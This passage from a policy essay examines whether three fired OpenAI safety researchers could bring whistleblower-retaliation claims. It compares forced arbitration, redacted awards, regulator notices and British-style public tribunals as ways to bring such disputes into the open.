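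More details of the company's investigation came out later in October. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, OpenAI reportedly fired the three after checking their personal phones and finding disappearing messages turned on in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood. Many people in technology use that setting routinely, though it could also look like an attempt to hide a leak. If the messages are gone, even a jury might never learn what was in them.

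### Whether the researchers have a claim

The law probably did not protect what they are accused of doing. Charlie Bullock, a policy director at LawAI, said that California law protects reports to the government or inside the company, but not reports to private third parties or the press. In the remarks Nolan quotes, Bullock added that it probably shouldn't protect disclosures to outside safety groups. METR is a private organization, though OpenAI invited it in.

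The three would have a better claim if they could show that they had also reported a danger or suspected violation to someone with authority at OpenAI, and that this report contributed to their firing. Their safety jobs would help them qualify as covered employees. But their public statements describe disagreements about openness and monitoring, and don't clearly identify a protected disclosure. They would lose if the company proved that it would have fired them anyway for mishandling information.

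No lawsuit or agency complaint by any of them had become public by early December. They may still bring claims, because section 1102.5 gives them three years to do so. If they accepted OpenAI's published arbitration terms, they may already have demanded arbitration privately.

Members of Congress have sought information that would normally come out in a legal proceeding. On October 29, twenty House Democrats led by Greg Casar of Texas sent OpenAI 11 sets of questions and asked for answers by November 13. They wanted to know what the researchers had shared, with whom, why it justified dismissal, and whether the company had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns. No reply had become public by early December. The signatories could not compel a reply because their party was in the minority, but Democrats will control the House from January, and its committees could then issue subpoenas.

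California's attorney general and the Federal Trade Commission have also opened investigations. Nolan describes these as inquiries into cybersecurity incidents and AI safety practices, so they may never examine the firings. The attorney general's subpoena could still uncover internal warnings that a retaliation case would also have revealed.

Two months after the firings, outsiders still do not know:

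- what information each researcher shared, and whether it was confidential;
- what OpenAI had authorized Korbak to tell METR;
- whether Wang opened the executive's email after she stopped needing it;
- whether OpenAI had punished other employees for similar conduct;
- who made the decision, and what that person knew about the researchers' safety concerns;
- whether any of them had made a protected disclosure.

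According to the lawmakers' letter, two OpenAI employees had warned executives about poor monitoring months before the break-in. The letter, as Constantin describes it, does not identify them, so it is unclear whether they were among the three.

OpenAI's earlier disputes also reached the public through the press. Woo and Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* that the company had fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov in 2024. They relied on a person with knowledge of the matter and could not say what either man had allegedly leaked. In January 2026, OpenAI fired the safety executive whom it accused of discriminating against a male colleague, an accusation she denies. Newser's *OpenAI Fires VP Who Wasn't on Board With 'Adult Mode'* (2026) names her as Ryan Beiermeister, a vice president who led product policy. Reporters can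 uncover a dispute and print both accounts, but they can't make a manager testify under oath.

### The case for privacy

Beiermeister's case also illustrates the best argument against public hearings, which is that privacy protects people on both sides from unproven accusations. If she sued, the discrimination accusation would enter a permanent court file under her name that every future employer could read. The male colleague might not want his account there either. A manager accused of ignoring a bioweapons risk could suffer the same damage, and may have no way to answer if the company settles.

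Trade secrets and dangerous technical information are weaker reasons to keep the whole case private, because a judge can seal them and leave the rest open. Sealing carries some risk, since a clerk or lawyer can file the wrong version of a document by mistake, and leaking dangerous technical information is worse than leaking a sales plan. Fewer people handle such material in arbitration. But this argument doesn't apply to most of the evidence in a retaliation case, including performance reviews and emails about who wanted the employee gone.

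The argument that arbitration costs less is more about access to a hearing than about secrecy, since a cheap hearing could also be public. In *Saturns for Rickshaws* (2001), the legal scholar Samuel Estreicher argued that litigation gives a few employees Cadillacs and the rest rickshaws, while arbitration would give most of them a decent ordinary car. Katz and colleagues' finding that many winning employees received too little to interest a trial lawyer supports Estreicher. The missing claims that Estlund identified are evidence against his argument, because a cheap and accessible forum should attract more claims, and arbitration attracted 97 percent fewer.

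Companies may also investigate more honestly if they don't expect every internal note to appear in court, which could matter for safety because engineers need to write down what went wrong. But keeping a dispute out of court isn't enough to make employees candid. OpenAI employees are now reportedly afraid to speak after a dispute that no court has heard.

### What different reforms would reveal

The table applies four possible changes to 100 retaliation claims. It assumes the claims would have the same mix of outcomes as the ordinary employment cases from 2019 and 2020 that Katz and colleagues studied, which is a large assumption for AI labs.

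| Change | What the public would see | What the regulator would see | What would stay hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban forced arbitration | Up to 100 complaints, about 21 cases with evidence | The same | Sealed material, and most evidence in cases that settle early |
| Publish redacted awards | About 20 decisions without names | The same | The 80 settled claims, and the documents behind the awards |
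| Notify a regulator of each claim | Perhaps an annual total | 100 notices, and any evidence it then demands | Nearly everything, from the public |
| Hold public tribunal hearings and publish decisions | A named, reasoned decision in each case that doesn't settle | The same, plus any claims the tribunal forwards | Claims that settle before a hearing |

A ban on forced arbitration would reveal the most to the public, but it needs an act of Congress, and Nadler's bill would be the clearest way to enact one. The ban would also encourage labs to pay workers more for their silence before they file anything, so the actual number of complaints would be below 100.

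Publishing redacted awards would be a smaller change. The financial industry's regulator already posts its arbitration awards online, although most give no reasons. In AI cases the reasons would be the valuable part, because they could show lawyers how arbitrators interpret "covered employee", even if the lab couldn't be identified. But arbitrators might write less if they knew strangers would read the award, and a company could still settle to avoid an unfavorable one.

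A notice to a regulator would reveal the least to the public, but it would alert officials to a claim as soon as the worker filed it, even if the claim later settled in arbitration. The notice could be a single page naming the company, the model and the danger. The regulator could then use its own powers to get the test results without waiting for the arbitration to end. California could probably require these notices itself. A rule that applied equally to lawsuits and arbitrations would leave every arbitration agreement in force, so it should be more likely to survive a court challenge than AB 51 was, though a lab might still bring one.

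A notice system is weak because it relies on officials to read and understand the notices. Some workers may also not want the state to know they are in a dispute. Britain addresses this second problem with a box on the form for starting an employment tribunal claim. A whistleblower can tick it if she wants the tribunal to send her claim to the relevant regulator.

British tribunals also come closest to offering hearings that are both cheap and public. An employment contract generally can't take away a worker's right to go to a tribunal, and the government has published tribunal decisions online since 2017. A researcher in Google DeepMind's London office could therefore bring a whistleblowing claim in public even if her contract required arbitration. British law protects reports that someone's health or safety is in danger, without requiring that the danger could kill a minimum number of people.

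Outsiders can sometimes get case documents as well as the decision. In *Guardian News & Media v Rozanov* (2022), a British appeal tribunal let the *Guardian* see documents from a banker's whistleblowing case after it had ended. But British employers also settle claims, often with confidentiality terms. Those terms can't lawfully prevent a protected disclosure.

The British experience also shows that fees can keep people from using a public forum. In July 2013 the government began charging up to £1,200 to bring a claim and have it heard. Claims fell by about two-thirds, and in 2017 the UK Supreme Court struck down the fees, partly because they kept people from getting a hearing. Even if an American tribunal for AI workers published every decision, the public could learn very little from it if few workers could afford to bring claims.
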